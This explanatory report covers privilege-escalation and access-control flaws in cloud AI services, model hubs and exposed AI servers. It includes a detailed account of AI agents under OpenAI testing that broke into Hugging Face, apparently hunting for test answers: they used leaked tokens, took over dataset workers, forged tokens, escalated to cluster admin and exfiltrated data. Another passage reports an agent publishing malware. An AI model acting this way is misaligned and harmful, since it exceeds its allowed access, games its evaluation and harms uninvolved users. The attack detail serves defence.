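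Google's position is easier to defend for Agent Engine than for Ray. Updating an agent means changing its code, so an administrator who grants that permission knows the user will be running programs, while one who makes someone a viewer has no reason to expect this. In mid-2026, Google Cloud still listed the Custom Code Service Agent as the identity for Ray application code. The listing doesn't show whether viewers can still reach the command window, but the identity behind it is the same.

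Vertex AI had had a similar problem before. SC Media's *Google fixes 2 Vertex AI flaws that could lead to privilege escalation* reports that in 2024 Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that custom training jobs ran with a service agent's broad permissions, and that Google fixed the flaws.

### What an agent can do by default

In March 2026, Unit 42 published *Double Agents*, a study of the same Agent Engine identity. The researchers deployed their own agent with a tool that requested credentials from the metadata service. *Double Agents* reports that the token the service returned let them read every file in their project's storage, although the agent didn't need any of those files.

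The test showed what any code inside an agent can do. It did not show a stranger breaking in, because the researchers owned both the agent and the project. Developers often reuse agents that other people have built, and someone who deploys one without reading it gives its author the service agent's rights, even though the author has no account on the project.

The token also gave the researchers access to some of Google's own resources. They downloaded restricted software images that Google uses to run agents, and found deployment files that named internal storage areas. They tried to open one of those areas but were denied access. Google confirmed that the service agent could not alter the images used in production, so an attacker could not have planted code in other customers' agents that way.

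Unit 42 also objected that the token's scopes covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and that customers could not edit them. A program needs both a scope and a matching permission to access data, and Google does not give the service agent permission to read anyone's mail by default. The broad scopes were therefore harmless on a standard installation, but the missing permission was the only safeguard. If an administrator later granted that permission by mistake, the token could use it.

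Google responded by documenting more clearly which accounts Vertex AI uses and what they do. It also changed the deployment procedure in its toolkit for building agents, so the researchers' original code may no longer work. Unit 42 does not report that Google reduced the service agent's rights. Google advised customers to replace the default service agent with their own account, with only the permissions the AI agent needs. The researchers welcomed the documentation but pointed out that even when a behaviour is documented, its security consequences may not be obvious.

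Google has since offered a separate kind of identity for agents. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity* says that agents don't share an identity by default, and that its tokens work only with a certificate belonging to the agent. A stolen token is therefore useless on another computer, but malicious code inside the agent can still use it there, so the agent's permissions still matter. In late 2025, Google Cloud's *Use agent identity with Vertex AI Agent Engine* recommended the feature for test environments only, a restriction that the newer *Agent Identity* page no longer lists.

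### Amazon checks the role once

Amazon's PassRole permission, the right to hand a role to a service, is meant to prevent this problem. Users need it for any execution role they attach to a machine or job. Without this check, anyone able to start a job could give it the most powerful role in the account.

Grzelak's *Privilege escalation with SageMaker and there's more hiding in execution roles* shows why the check is not enough. AWS checks PassRole only when someone sets the role, not when the code that runs with it changes. A SageMaker notebook can have a start-up script, which Amazon calls a "lifecycle configuration". A user with the right permissions can replace the script on an existing notebook and restart the notebook. The new script then runs with the notebook's role, even if the user never had permission to pass that role.

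Grzelak, who works for the cloud security company Plerion, found the same pattern in Amazon's ordinary virtual machines in 2016 and points to further examples in services unrelated to AI. The resulting advice is to treat permission to change start-up code as permission to "run arbitrary code as the execution role". Grzelak hesitates to call this a vulnerability and suggests it is an unfortunate side effect of the platform's design. That seems fair, since each permission does what its description says. But an administrator who reads "update notebook" is unlikely to think of it as permission to use the notebook's role.

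Sometimes a user can gain extra rights without changing anything. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for building AI agents, includes code interpreters, which run whatever code a caller sends. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* explains that if a customer gives a custom interpreter its own execution role, anyone allowed to call the interpreter can in effect use that role. Setting the interpreter to "Sandbox" mode blocks access to many of Amazon's services but still allows some storage operations.

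Amazon has reduced the rights in SageMaker's default role. According to SentinelOne's *Understanding Threat Vectors in Using Amazon SageMaker AI*, the reduction applies only to newly created roles, so a company that set up SageMaker years ago may still have the old role with its broader rights. Changing existing roles could break jobs that rely on them, which explains why Amazon left them unchanged.

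Turning off root access in a SageMaker notebook would not close the route that Grzelak describes, because code in the notebook can normally use the execution role without it. This makes a widely quoted figure about root access less relevant than it looks. AWSInsider's *Cloud AI Risk Report Highlights Amazon SageMaker Root Access Exposures* (2025) relays a finding by the security company Tenable that 90.5% of organisations using SageMaker had left root access on, as it is by default, for at least one notebook. That figure also includes organisations that had turned root access off on all their other notebooks.

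### Azure: from a storage account to the whole subscription

Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning keeps the scripts for its pipelines (sequences of automated steps, such as cleaning data and then training a model) in a linked storage account. Orca Security, a cloud security company, created a test user who could read and write that storage account and nothing else. The user replaced one of the scripts, and on the next scheduled run Azure executed the new script under the identity of the machine that ran the job.

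The script's access depended on that identity. In one test, the machine's identity had administrator rights over a key vault, a service for storing secrets, and the script read a secret from it. In another, the script obtained a token for the machine's creator, because Azure turned on single sign-on for these machines by default. The creator owned the subscription, the unit in which a customer holds its Azure resources, and the script used the token to make the test user an owner too.

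Infosecurity Magazine's *Privilege Escalation Flaw Found in Azure Machine Learning Service* reported in July 2025 that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a full subscription. This was possible only if a subscription owner had created the machine, which a careful company would avoid but a small team could easily do. If the creator had fewer permissions, the attacker would have gained less access.

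Microsoft told Orca Security that this was intended, because it treats access to the linked storage account as equivalent to access to the machine. It updated its documentation to say so. The researchers replied that the key vault in their test was outside Azure Machine Learning, so even if the storage and the machine share a security boundary, the attack went beyond it. This is a good reply, because a customer might accept that someone who can edit the scripts can interfere with the pipeline without expecting that person to gain control of everything the machine's creator owns.

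Microsoft then changed the product anyway. Azure now copies the code when someone registers a pipeline component, so later edits to the stored script don't affect jobs already scheduled. Orca Security considers this essentially a fix. Microsoft also promised to turn single sign-on off by default in a future version.

Notebooks had a similar weakness. NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* describes how a user with the Reader role could first request the key to the storage account that held the workspace's notebooks. With the key, the Reader could edit a colleague's notebook and wait for the colleague or a scheduled job to run it. The added code could obtain the colleague's token and use it to collect the passwords and keys that the workspace stored for other databases. Each step used a legitimate function, and requesting the key was the only one that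 should have been blocked for a Reader.

Other researchers had already reported that Readers could obtain keys through a related function, which Microsoft had fixed. NetSPI found that a second function still returned the notebook storage key, and Microsoft promptly fixed that too. People with permission to change the workspace can still obtain the keys, and anyone with write access to the storage can still edit notebooks.

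Running a job with the rights of the person who started it is safe only if the only people who can change its code are those who should be able to. Google added this option for scheduled notebooks in September 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes*, such a notebook can open only what its user can open. This prevents users from gaining rights through their own notebooks. But if a colleague can edit the notebook, running it as its owner gives the colleague the owner's rights. The Azure attacks relied on jobs that ran with a person's rights, and that person was the victim.

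### ChatGPT and its own cloud credentials

A user can sometimes obtain a service identity's token without running any code. In November 2025, SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* reported a flaw found by Jacob Krut, a security engineer at Open Security. Krut was building a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT customized for a particular purpose. The builder of a custom GPT can define "Actions", which make OpenAI's servers fetch information from an outside web address.

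Those servers ran on Azure and could reach its metadata service. Krut supplied an ordinary outside address that redirected the server there. This was server-side request forgery, the same kind of flaw that Bishop Fox had used to obtain credentials through Ray's dashboard.

Azure's metadata service guards against such requests by requiring an extra header, a labelled line of information that a program must add deliberately and ordinary web requests lack. But BeyondMachines' *SSRF vulnerability in ChatGPT Custom GPTs Actions exposes Azure cloud infrastructure* explains that users could create their own API keys for an Action, which let Krut supply the missing header. The developers had a good reason to offer this feature, since outside services expect keys under many different names. The safeguard fails when attackers can choose both the address and the header, as they could here.

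*ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions* (Underhill, 2025) describes the flaw as high in severity, and OpenAI has patched it. Krut had permission to build a custom GPT but gained a token that belonged to OpenAI's infrastructure. A server that fetches addresses for users has to check every address it is redirected to, because checking only the original address still allows this attack.

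### Intended behaviour or vulnerability?

Cloud providers have reacted to these findings in different ways, and it is hard to find a consistent rule in their decisions.

Before April 2026, Google's software library for Vertex AI uploaded models to a storage area with a predictable name and did not check who owned it. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes how an attacker could create a storage area with that name first, receive the victim's model and swap it for a malicious one. The attacker had about 2.5 seconds to make the swap, which an automated program could manage. When the victim deployed the model, loading it ran the attacker's code, which stole the service identity's token. In the researchers' test environment, that token let them read models from other deployments and list the names of the project's data tables.

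In the second case, AWS (2026) disclosed that someone who could write to SageMaker's stored model files could replace one with a file that ran their code when SageMaker loaded it.

| Finding | What the attacker could do at the start | Provider's response |
|---|---|---|
| Ray on Vertex AI | View a cluster | Google called it intended |
| Agent Engine | Update an agent | Google called it intended |
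| Azure notebooks | Read the workspace | Microsoft fixed it |
| Azure pipeline scripts | Write to the linked storage | Microsoft called it intended, then changed the product |
| SageMaker model files | Write to the stored models | Amazon issued CVE numbers and fixed it |
| Vertex AI model uploads | Nothing in the victim's project | Google gave it top severity and fixed it |

Responsibility is easiest to assign in the last row. The attacker had no rights in the victim's project, so nobody could argue that the customer had granted them. In the other rows, the attacker starts with some permission, and a provider can say that the customer should have been more careful about granting it.

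But providers don't apply this argument evenly. In both the SageMaker and the Azure pipeline cases, someone with write access to storage could run code under a more powerful identity. Amazon recorded this as a vulnerability, but Microsoft did not. Microsoft closed a path that began with a read-only role, while Google defended a path that also began with one. Microsoft and Google do record privilege escalation in their AI services, so a general refusal to do so doesn't explain the difference. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a case that Microsoft recorded in Azure's machine-learning computers, and Google issued a security bulletin in July 2026 about a missing permission check that affected its Colab Enterprise notebooks.

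Amazon and Google fixed the model-file flaws in new versions of software libraries, which a company can install. When a provider calls a behaviour intended, there may be no CVE number or fixed version, so the company has to work out for itself what its viewers and editors can reach through the identities their jobs run under.

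## What can go wrong when a model hub processes its users' files?

A model hub can run a user's program by accident, whereas a customer who submits a training job to a managed cloud service knowingly sends it a program. Users upload models and datasets, the hub's machines open many of these files, and some formats can hold instructions as well as data. The author of such a file may gain the rights of the hub's service identity without having permission to start a job.

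### Why a hub opens the files it stores

Model hubs open users' files to provide features beyond storage. Hugging Face, for example, shows visitors the first rows of a dataset, so one of its workers (programs that process files in the background) has to find the data, read it and return a sample. Converting an upload to another format also requires opening it. Hubs also host demonstrations, such as Hugging Face's Spaces.

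A Space is known to be a program, so the hub can plan to keep it away from anything valuable. The danger of a dataset preview is less obvious because the worker that generates it runs the hub's own code. That worker may hold the credentials it needs for private datasets, storage and databases, which are safe only as long as no dataset can change what the worker does.

### How a model or dataset can carry a program

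Software needs instructions for combining a model's weights. For common designs, these are built in, and the software needs only a configuration file with the model's settings. A new design needs its own Python code, which the model's authors publish with the weights. To load such a model with the widely used Transformers library, a user turns on a setting called `trust_remote_code`. The library then downloads the code and runs it with the same permissions as the user.

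Loading a model saved as a pickle file can run code, even if the model has no separate code file. Loading the objects that Ray moves between machines can do the same. A dataset can come with a loading script, or with a configuration that specifies where the loader should find the data. If the loader follows that configuration without checking it enough, the dataset's author can control the loader.

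ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports a case that JFrog found in November 2026. An AI agent published a fake Llama model on Hugging Face whose configuration pointed the loader to malicious Python files. Loading the model with `trust_remote_code` on would have run these files before the library read any weights. The agent's own machine ran the files 14 seconds after the upload, which published the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later, the same account published a model with no weights at all, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of other victims.

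### How many shared models come with code?

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted the models on five platforms that come with their own code. The researchers collected the file list of every model repository and selected the repositories with a "custom code" tag or file names that loading software recognises. Many repositories also contain scripts unrelated to loading, so the researchers traced which code the loading software could reach. This reduced the number of Python files from 128,487 to 67,009.

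They then used several tools to search that code for known weaknesses without running it. The table includes the results from two of them, Bandit and Semgrep.

| Platform | Model repositories | With custom code | Share of those flagged by Bandit | Share of those flagged by Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.7%) | 7.7% | 4.6% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.2%) | 31.9% | 4.5% |
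| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.6%) | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.2% | 38.5% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.0% | 12.5% |

These figures do not show how many models are malicious. Most of Bandit's findings are minor. On Hugging Face, 78% of them were "assert" statements, a common debugging aid. Semgrep's findings are more relevant, because on the three large platforms more than half of the weaknesses it classified involved unsafe loading of stored objects, the problem with pickle. But an author can use pickle carelessly without meaning any harm. The count of models with custom code is somewhat high, because the researchers counted any repository that had a file with the right name, and counted everything on OpenMMLab because it has its own loading library.

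The 1.7% includes some very popular models. DeepSeek-R1 is the paper's example of a model that people load with `trust_remote_code` on. The number of such repositories created on Hugging Face each month has grown from a few dozen in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025. The researchers also read more than 600 developer discussions and found persistent confusion about what running a stranger's code entails.

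Siddiq and colleagues also tried malware scanners of the kind that Hugging Face uses, and these found nothing in the custom code that could run during loading. This offers limited reassurance because the scanners mainly look for malicious content inside saved model files, and the custom code is in separate Python files.

### Formats that promise safety

One possible solution is to describe a model in a format that holds only data, such as JSON, a plain-text format for structured information. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) tested how well this works. It compared the documented safeguards of five machine-learning frameworks and five hubs. It then examined the code of two tools advertised as safe ways to load a complete model, the "safe mode" of Keras (a framework for building neural networks) and Skops (a library for saving scikit-learn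 models).

The researchers found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a malicious model run arbitrary code while it was being loaded. In the first, a Keras configuration file, which is JSON and contains no code, could name an ordinary Python function already on the user's machine in place of one of the model's layers, and Keras would import and call it. Keras's developers then limited imports to trusted modules, but the researchers found functions in those modules that they could misuse, including one that turned off safe mode.

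In the third flaw, Keras ignored safe mode without warning the user when it loaded files in HDF5, an older format. Google's security team declined to treat this as a vulnerability because it no longer regarded safe mode as a "security boundary". Keras's developers disagreed and fixed it in version 3.11.3. Their view is reasonable, because a setting called "safe mode" leads users to expect protection.

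Two of the flaws in Skops are small-scale authorization failures. Skops requires users to approve any unfamiliar components before it loads a model, but it checked one part of a component's description and used another to determine what to run. A user could therefore approve something harmless and end up running a different function.

Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs with documented scanning. Digregorio and colleagues found that an attacker could distribute models that exploited the new flaws without its scanners detecting them. The scanners are still useful against known tricks. By April 2025, Protect AI, one of the companies that scan models for Hugging Face, had reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models.

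Stricter formats exist, but they have drawbacks. ONNX, for example, describes a model as a series of predefined operations, which makes it hard to hide a program in the file but also rules out many unusual designs. Files that hold only weights are safer too, but the user then has to get the model's code elsewhere and decide whether to trust it.

Both studies mostly concern people who download a malicious file and open it on their own machines. When the hub itself opens the file, the attacker's code runs on the hub's systems, alongside other users' data.

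### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems by uploading datasets. The agents ran on models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill, and Hugging Face believes they were looking for the test's solutions.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose agents had broken in. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27, reconstructs the intrusion in detail. OpenAI, which owned the models, later published its own technical report. Both companies have reputations to protect, but their accounts agree on most of the important steps.

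*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's summary of the attack. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 02:28 UTC on July 9 and 14:14 UTC on July 13. The agents took some of these actions elsewhere while preparing, and they spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. Forty-four percent of all the actions took place on Saturday, July 11.

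The agents began with ordinary users' accounts. According to OpenAI, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' tokens in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform. Hugging Face accepted the tokens because they were genuine, and it let the accounts publish datasets because that is a normal use of the hub.

### How a dataset took over a worker

The first malicious dataset used HDF5, a format that lets a file refer to data stored elsewhere. The agents gave a location on the worker itself. When they requested a preview, the worker opened that location with its own permissions and returned the contents as if they were rows of the dataset. The contents included the worker's environment, the set of values a program receives when it starts, which in this case contained secrets and tokens.

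Hugging Face had a list of web addresses that datasets could refer to. Hatagale reports in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that this list blocked an earlier attempt to make the worker contact the metadata service. But nobody had decided which local files a dataset could refer to, so the worker became a confused deputy that would open any file its own account could open.

The second malicious dataset ran code. Its configuration contained a template, which is text with expressions that a program evaluates and replaces with the results. The worker evaluated the agents' template without a sandbox, and so ran their instructions inside Hugging Face's production systems. The mistake was to treat text from any user as something to execute. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face described both routes as ways of running code, but its later reconstruction shows that the first route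 only exposed files.

According to OpenAI, agents eventually ran code on 41 of the workers. The workers could read and write datasets on the hub, so the agents left instructions in a public dataset and collected the results from it, without needing a direct connection to any worker. Blocking all unfamiliar outside addresses would not have stopped this exchange, because it went through Hugging Face's own service.

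### From one worker to several clusters

After that, the agents needed hardly any more software flaws. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* finds that nearly all the remaining steps used credentials the systems were built to accept or permissions someone had already granted.

The workers ran in a Kubernetes cluster. Code in a worker could get the host machine's credentials from the metadata service, and the agents used them to authenticate to the cluster as that machine. A worker that prepares previews presumably doesn't need the machine's identity, but nothing blocked its access to the metadata service. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face blocked this access across the cluster after the incident.

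The machine's rights were fairly narrow. When one agent tried to use them to list other workloads or read the cluster's secrets, it was denied access. However, Kubernetes lets a machine request tokens for the service identities of programs that run on it, because the machine has to pass those tokens to the programs. The agents used this function to get 24-hour tokens for a storage component.

The storage component's role included permission to create workloads anywhere in the cluster. There should have been a second check on this permission. Kubernetes can reject workloads with dangerous privileges, but this cluster had no rule to do so. The agents created a privileged workload with access to the underlying machine's files, gained root on that machine and spread to eleven machines. A permissions page would not have shown that the preview worker's effective rights extended this far.

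The agents could now read secrets that the cluster stored for other services. One record contained 136 keys, including a credential for the tool that managed access to Hugging Face's clusters. The company had given several clusters the same credential and had mistakenly put the credential's identity in the Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights. Using it immediately gave the agents full administrative rights on two clusters, within one second of each other according to trackr.live. OpenAI gives a slightly different account, in which the agents gained administrator-level access to one cluster and created a privileged workload in another.

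The damage resulted from two separate decisions, to share one credential across clusters and to give it more rights than the tool needed. Separate credentials would have limited the exposure from a stolen one to a single cluster, and narrower rights would have made sharing the credential a much smaller mistake.

The stored secrets also included a private key for signing identity tokens, which let the agents sign their own. OpenAI reports that an agent used a forged token to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. Hugging Face's service accepted the token because its signature was correct.

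This was possible because the signing key was kept where someone with control of the cluster could read it. Encrypting the stored secrets doesn't solve that problem, because the cluster decrypts a secret for any caller that passes its authorisation checks. Forged tokens are also hard to spot, because the service that normally issues tokens has no record of them.

The agents used another stolen key to join Hugging Face's private network from an outside machine, which got them past the network restrictions around its source code. They also obtained a token for an automated GitHub identity that could change code in a few internal repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one worker to administering several clusters.

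### What the agents read and what stopped them

Hugging Face found that the agents read the content of five customer datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of hacking skill. The only other customer records they read were operational data about searches on the dataset server. The company found no changes to public models, datasets or Spaces, and its published software packages were clean. According to noze, the agents read an internal database but never wrote to it, and network records rule out bulk copying.

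The figure of five datasets covers only customer content. OpenAI reports that the agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and collected credentials for its cloud accounts and internal messaging. They moved some private data through public datasets on the hub. In one case they encrypted a private archive, split it into five parts and uploaded the parts to a public dataset, where other agents could fetch them.

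The accounts differ on whether the agents changed any source code. noze summarises Hugging Face's review as finding no unauthorised commits or branches. OpenAI writes that agents modified a private repository, opened a draft pull request and triggered an automatic build that contacted an outside address. Someone then closed the request and deleted the branch, so the change never reached a product. Hugging Face's review may have described only what remained after the deletion, but neither company has explained the difference.

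Several controls worked. Hugging Face's cloud permissions blocked every real attempt to alter its cloud resources, according to Hatagale, whose employer sells security testing. The agents had permission to propose code changes, but a rule in the build system prevented malicious edits to build scripts from running. trackr.live attributes this to the build system checking what was about to run instead of treating a request from a familiar identity as safe.

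Hugging Face's monitoring also detected the attack while it was happening. It linked the separate warning signs but did not raise the alert's priority or notify the staff on duty, which gave the agents more time on a weekend.

### Isolation between customers

Hugging Face's customers share workers and many other services, so software has to keep their data apart. A service checks each user's token before it opens a private file, so anyone who can forge tokens can reach every private file behind that check. The agents took only a few files, partly because of what they were looking for and partly because controls stopped them. A thief interested in commercial models might have taken much more.

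The same agents also broke into an application that a customer had published on Modal, a cloud company that runs its customers' programs. The application accepted and ran code without a login. The agents took full control of its container, the enclosed environment in which it ran, and used it as a base for their work against Hugging Face. They did not get from the container into Modal's own systems, and OpenAI quotes Modal as confirming that its isolation was "not compromised in any way".

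The comparison is slightly unfair to Hugging Face. Modal's business is running strangers' code, so it has good reason to treat each container as hostile. Hugging Face built its dataset workers to run its own code and gave them the level of access suited to trusted code. Once a dataset could run code in a worker, that worker needed the same kind of isolation as a Modal container.

### What Hugging Face changed

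Hugging Face closed both routes through its dataset processing and rebuilt the machines that the agents had taken over. It also replaced the affected credentials, including the signing key, and began replacing others as a precaution. An old signing key remains usable until every service stops accepting it, and services that cache the accepted keys can take longer to do so.

The company introduced stricter rules on which workloads its clusters can start, which addresses the step that gave the agents root access. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

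It advised all users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity. The owners of the 14 leaked credentials needed to replace theirs, because the tokens had been public before the agents found them and fixing the dataset workers would not have stopped anyone else from using them.

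## How common are these failures, and how soon are they attacked?

The break-ins at OpenAI and Hugging Face made the news because they were unusual, so they are a poor guide to how often access checks fail. Better evidence comes from scans, in which researchers count the servers anyone on the internet can reach, and from honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks. Nearly all of these figures come from companies that sell protection against the problem they measure. The figures may still be accurate, but the companies have little reason to choose cautious definitions.

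### Counting servers on the internet

The largest count is by Censys, which scans all public addresses in IPv4, the internet's older address system, and sells tools for finding exposed systems. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys found 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, 63% more than in October 2025. The count covered 44 products, according to *Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026).

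Most of those servers don't run the kinds of platform described so far. 113,926 of them run n8n, a tool that links applications and AI models into automatic workflows, and more than 54,000 run control panels for an AI agent called OpenClaw. Like an LLM gateway, though, n8n stores the credentials for every system it connects.

The total also depends on what Censys counts. In July, *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reported that Censys's preview of the same research gave more than 294,000 addresses for 43 tools. The final total is about 9% lower, even though it covers one more product. The growth rate barely changed between the two versions, so it is probably more reliable than the total.

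Mysterium VPN counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, the addresses at which programs accept requests, and only 2% of them (about 735) had an HTTP login, according to *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026). An HTTP login rejects requests that lack valid credentials, usually with code 401. Many applications instead send every visitor an ordinary page with a login form. A scan that recognised only HTTP logins would have counted those applications as unprotected, so the figure does not mean that 98% of the endpoints let strangers in.

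### Did open Ollama servers increase 22-fold?

Ollama is an open-source program for running language models on the user's own hardware, and Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* lists it among the tools that ship without a login. The best recent count, by longform.social, found 25,000 to 30,000 exposed Ollama servers on May 11, 2026. It used Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, and checked the result against Censys's data.

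A stranger who reaches one of these servers can use the model for free. They can also delete models, fill the disk with new ones or create a model that follows their hidden instructions, as insecurestack points out in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*.

Nearly all of the 22-fold increase reported in AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* arises because the earlier count missed most of the servers that already existed. The article compares about 25,000 servers in April 2026 with the 1,139 that Cisco's researchers found in September 2025. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found Ollama on about 21,100 machines in a single day that same September. The increase from the Censys count is about 18%, though the two counts used different methods.

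### Do one in ten LiteLLM gateways accept the example key?

In February 2026, Wiz used Shodan to find 3,074 public LiteLLM gateways and tested whether they accepted the example master key, "sk-1234". Wiz reported that 294 of them (9.6%) accepted that key or required no login, but The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234"* (2026) states that all 294 accepted the key.

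Both descriptions are correct, because a gateway with no master key accepts any token, including the example key. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* confirmed this on a working gateway. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports 191 gateways with no login, which leaves 103 that actually used the example key.

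| State of the gateway | Gateways | Share of 3,074 |
|---|---|---|
| No master key, so any token works | 191 | 6.2% |
| Master key left as "sk-1234" | 103 | 3.4% |
| All that accepted the example key | 294 | 9.6% |

Removing the example key from the setup guide might have helped the 103, but it would not have helped the larger group, who never turned the login on. The key was still in the guide in September 2026, above a warning to replace it.

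Nobody knows the current share. Wiz repeated the search in August and found more than 85,000 gateways, nearly 28 times as many as before, but concluded that most were honeypots or test systems. By comparison, Censys found that the number of exposed LiteLLM servers grew 97% over nine months.

### What a count leaves out

Besides decoys, a count can include servers that are public on purpose, such as one a university runs so that anyone can try its model, and servers with a working login. For example, longform.social puts the number of exposed Open WebUI servers at roughly 63,000, based on the titles of their web pages. Login pages also have titles, so that count can include servers that require a login.

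Version numbers have a similar weakness. Censys could read the version on 89% of the exposed n8n servers, and 76% of those ran a release with at least one critical flaw. But some of those flaws work only with particular settings, and Censys cautions that exposure does not prove a server is vulnerable. The more direct method is to test whether a server grants access, as Wiz did with the example key. Intruder, another security company, sent "Hello" to Ollama servers that listed a model, because a reply from the model would prove that the server was open.

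Scans also miss many systems. About a fifth of the Ollama servers on Shodan did not use Ollama's standard port (the numbered channel on which a program listens), so a scan of only that port would have missed them. Scans from outside also cannot reach private networks. According to Wiz's data, LiteLLM is in about a third of cloud environments, so the public gateways are probably a small part of the total. Private gateways are safer from outsiders, but an employee can still exploit a missing role check on them. The browser attack on Ray worked against developers' own machines, which an outside scan would not list.

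### Five months between MLflow's fix and the first recorded attack

CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* gives a timeline for the flaw that left MLflow's job and trace routes open.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| February 18 | MLflow's developers fix the code | −2 |
| February 20 | They release the fix in version 3.10.0 | 0 |
| May 15 | Huntr publishes the CVE | 84 |
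| June 24 | CrowdSec begins looking for attacks | 124 |
| July 20 | CrowdSec records the first attempt | 150 |

An operator who upgraded on the day the CVE appeared did so 66 days before the first recorded attempt to exploit the flaw. This record shows no harm from waiting for the CVE, but the server had remained vulnerable for 84 days after a fix was available, during which anyone could read the corrected code and work out the flaw in the old version.

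CrowdSec had no rule for detecting this attack on MLflow until June 24, so its records are evidence of only 26 days without attacks, not 150. CrowdSec, which sells lists of hostile addresses to block, describes the gap between the fix and public awareness as "the window attackers work in". That is plausible, but its data cannot confirm it for MLflow because CrowdSec was not yet checking for the attack.

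CrowdSec logged 352 attempts from 129 addresses over 17 days, with the highest counts on the last days. The data don't show how many servers the senders got into. The public test for the flaw only checks whether a server lists its jobs without a login, and a curious researcher would send the same request as a criminal. CrowdSec still classes 79% of the attempts as aimed at taking over infrastructure and 17% as preparation for ransomware. If most of the requests resemble the public test, it is hard to see how anyone could infer so much about motive from them.

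### LiteLLM gateways attacked before the CVE

Attackers were using LiteLLM's flaw with made-up tokens (CVE-2026-59822) before the CVE was published, so operators who waited for the CVE patched too late. LiteLLM released the fix in April 2026. Wiz's honeypots recorded attacks on July 7, ten weeks after the fix and one day before the CVE appeared, according to Expert Insights. CISA listed the flaw as exploited on September 2, at least eight weeks after attacks began. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that federal agencies had until September 16 to address it.

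Wiz believes that attackers often use fixes to AI software to develop their attacks, as soon as the fixes appear in public code. Wiz does not show that this happened with LiteLLM, where someone may have found the flaw independently.

The median n8n server in Censys's scan was about four months behind the latest version. With the same delay, an MLflow server would have received its fix around June 20, a month before the first recorded attempt, but a LiteLLM gateway would still have been vulnerable when the attacks began.

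Censys also has evidence that many operators put off upgrading until a serious flaw is disclosed. Among servers running Cleo, a file-transfer product unrelated to AI, a median of 1.9% upgraded each month until the disclosure of a critical flaw in late 2024 raised the rate to 38.4%. After a second fix and reports of attacks, 63% had upgraded by January. Operators of AI platforms who wait like this will sometimes learn about a flaw after attackers do. Release notes can't be relied on for warning either, as MLflow's one-line entry showed, so it is safer to install updates on a regular schedule, whether or not they seem urgent.

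### Which flaws have attackers used?

CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, the closest thing to an official answer, lists at least four of the flaws described in earlier sections. A listing shows that a flaw has been attacked, but not how many times or whether the attacks did much damage.

| Flaw | What it allowed | Added |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248, Langflow | A stranger could run code through the code-checking route | 2025 |
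| CVE-2026-42271, LiteLLM | Any user could start a program by testing an MCP connection | June 2026 |
| CVE-2025-62593, Ray | A web page could submit jobs through a developer's browser | August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-59822, LiteLLM | A made-up token opened an MCP session | September 2026 |

The catalogue contains other flaws in the same products. Langflow had four entries by July 2026, and ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports another in August, CVE-2026-9198. In May, CISA had already added CVE-2026-42208, a LiteLLM flaw that let attackers tamper with the gateway's database queries without logging in.

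In September it also added a flaw in Starlette, the library FastAPI is built on. Exploiting the flaw in LiteLLM's connection test on its own required a valid key, but an attacker who combined it with the Starlette flaw needed none. Wiz, citing other researchers, reports that the Qilin ransomware group has used the combination.

A flaw without a CVE number can't appear in the catalogue, however often attackers use it. LiteLLM's security policy treats setup mistakes, including a missing master key, as "explicitly not in scope", so the weakness that Wiz found on 294 gateways has no entry. Attackers still used it on Wiz's honeypots, where they logged in with "sk-1234" and asked the model behind the gateway to name itself, apparently to decide whether its keys were worth stealing.

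### Attacks on decoys, attacks on victims and demonstrations

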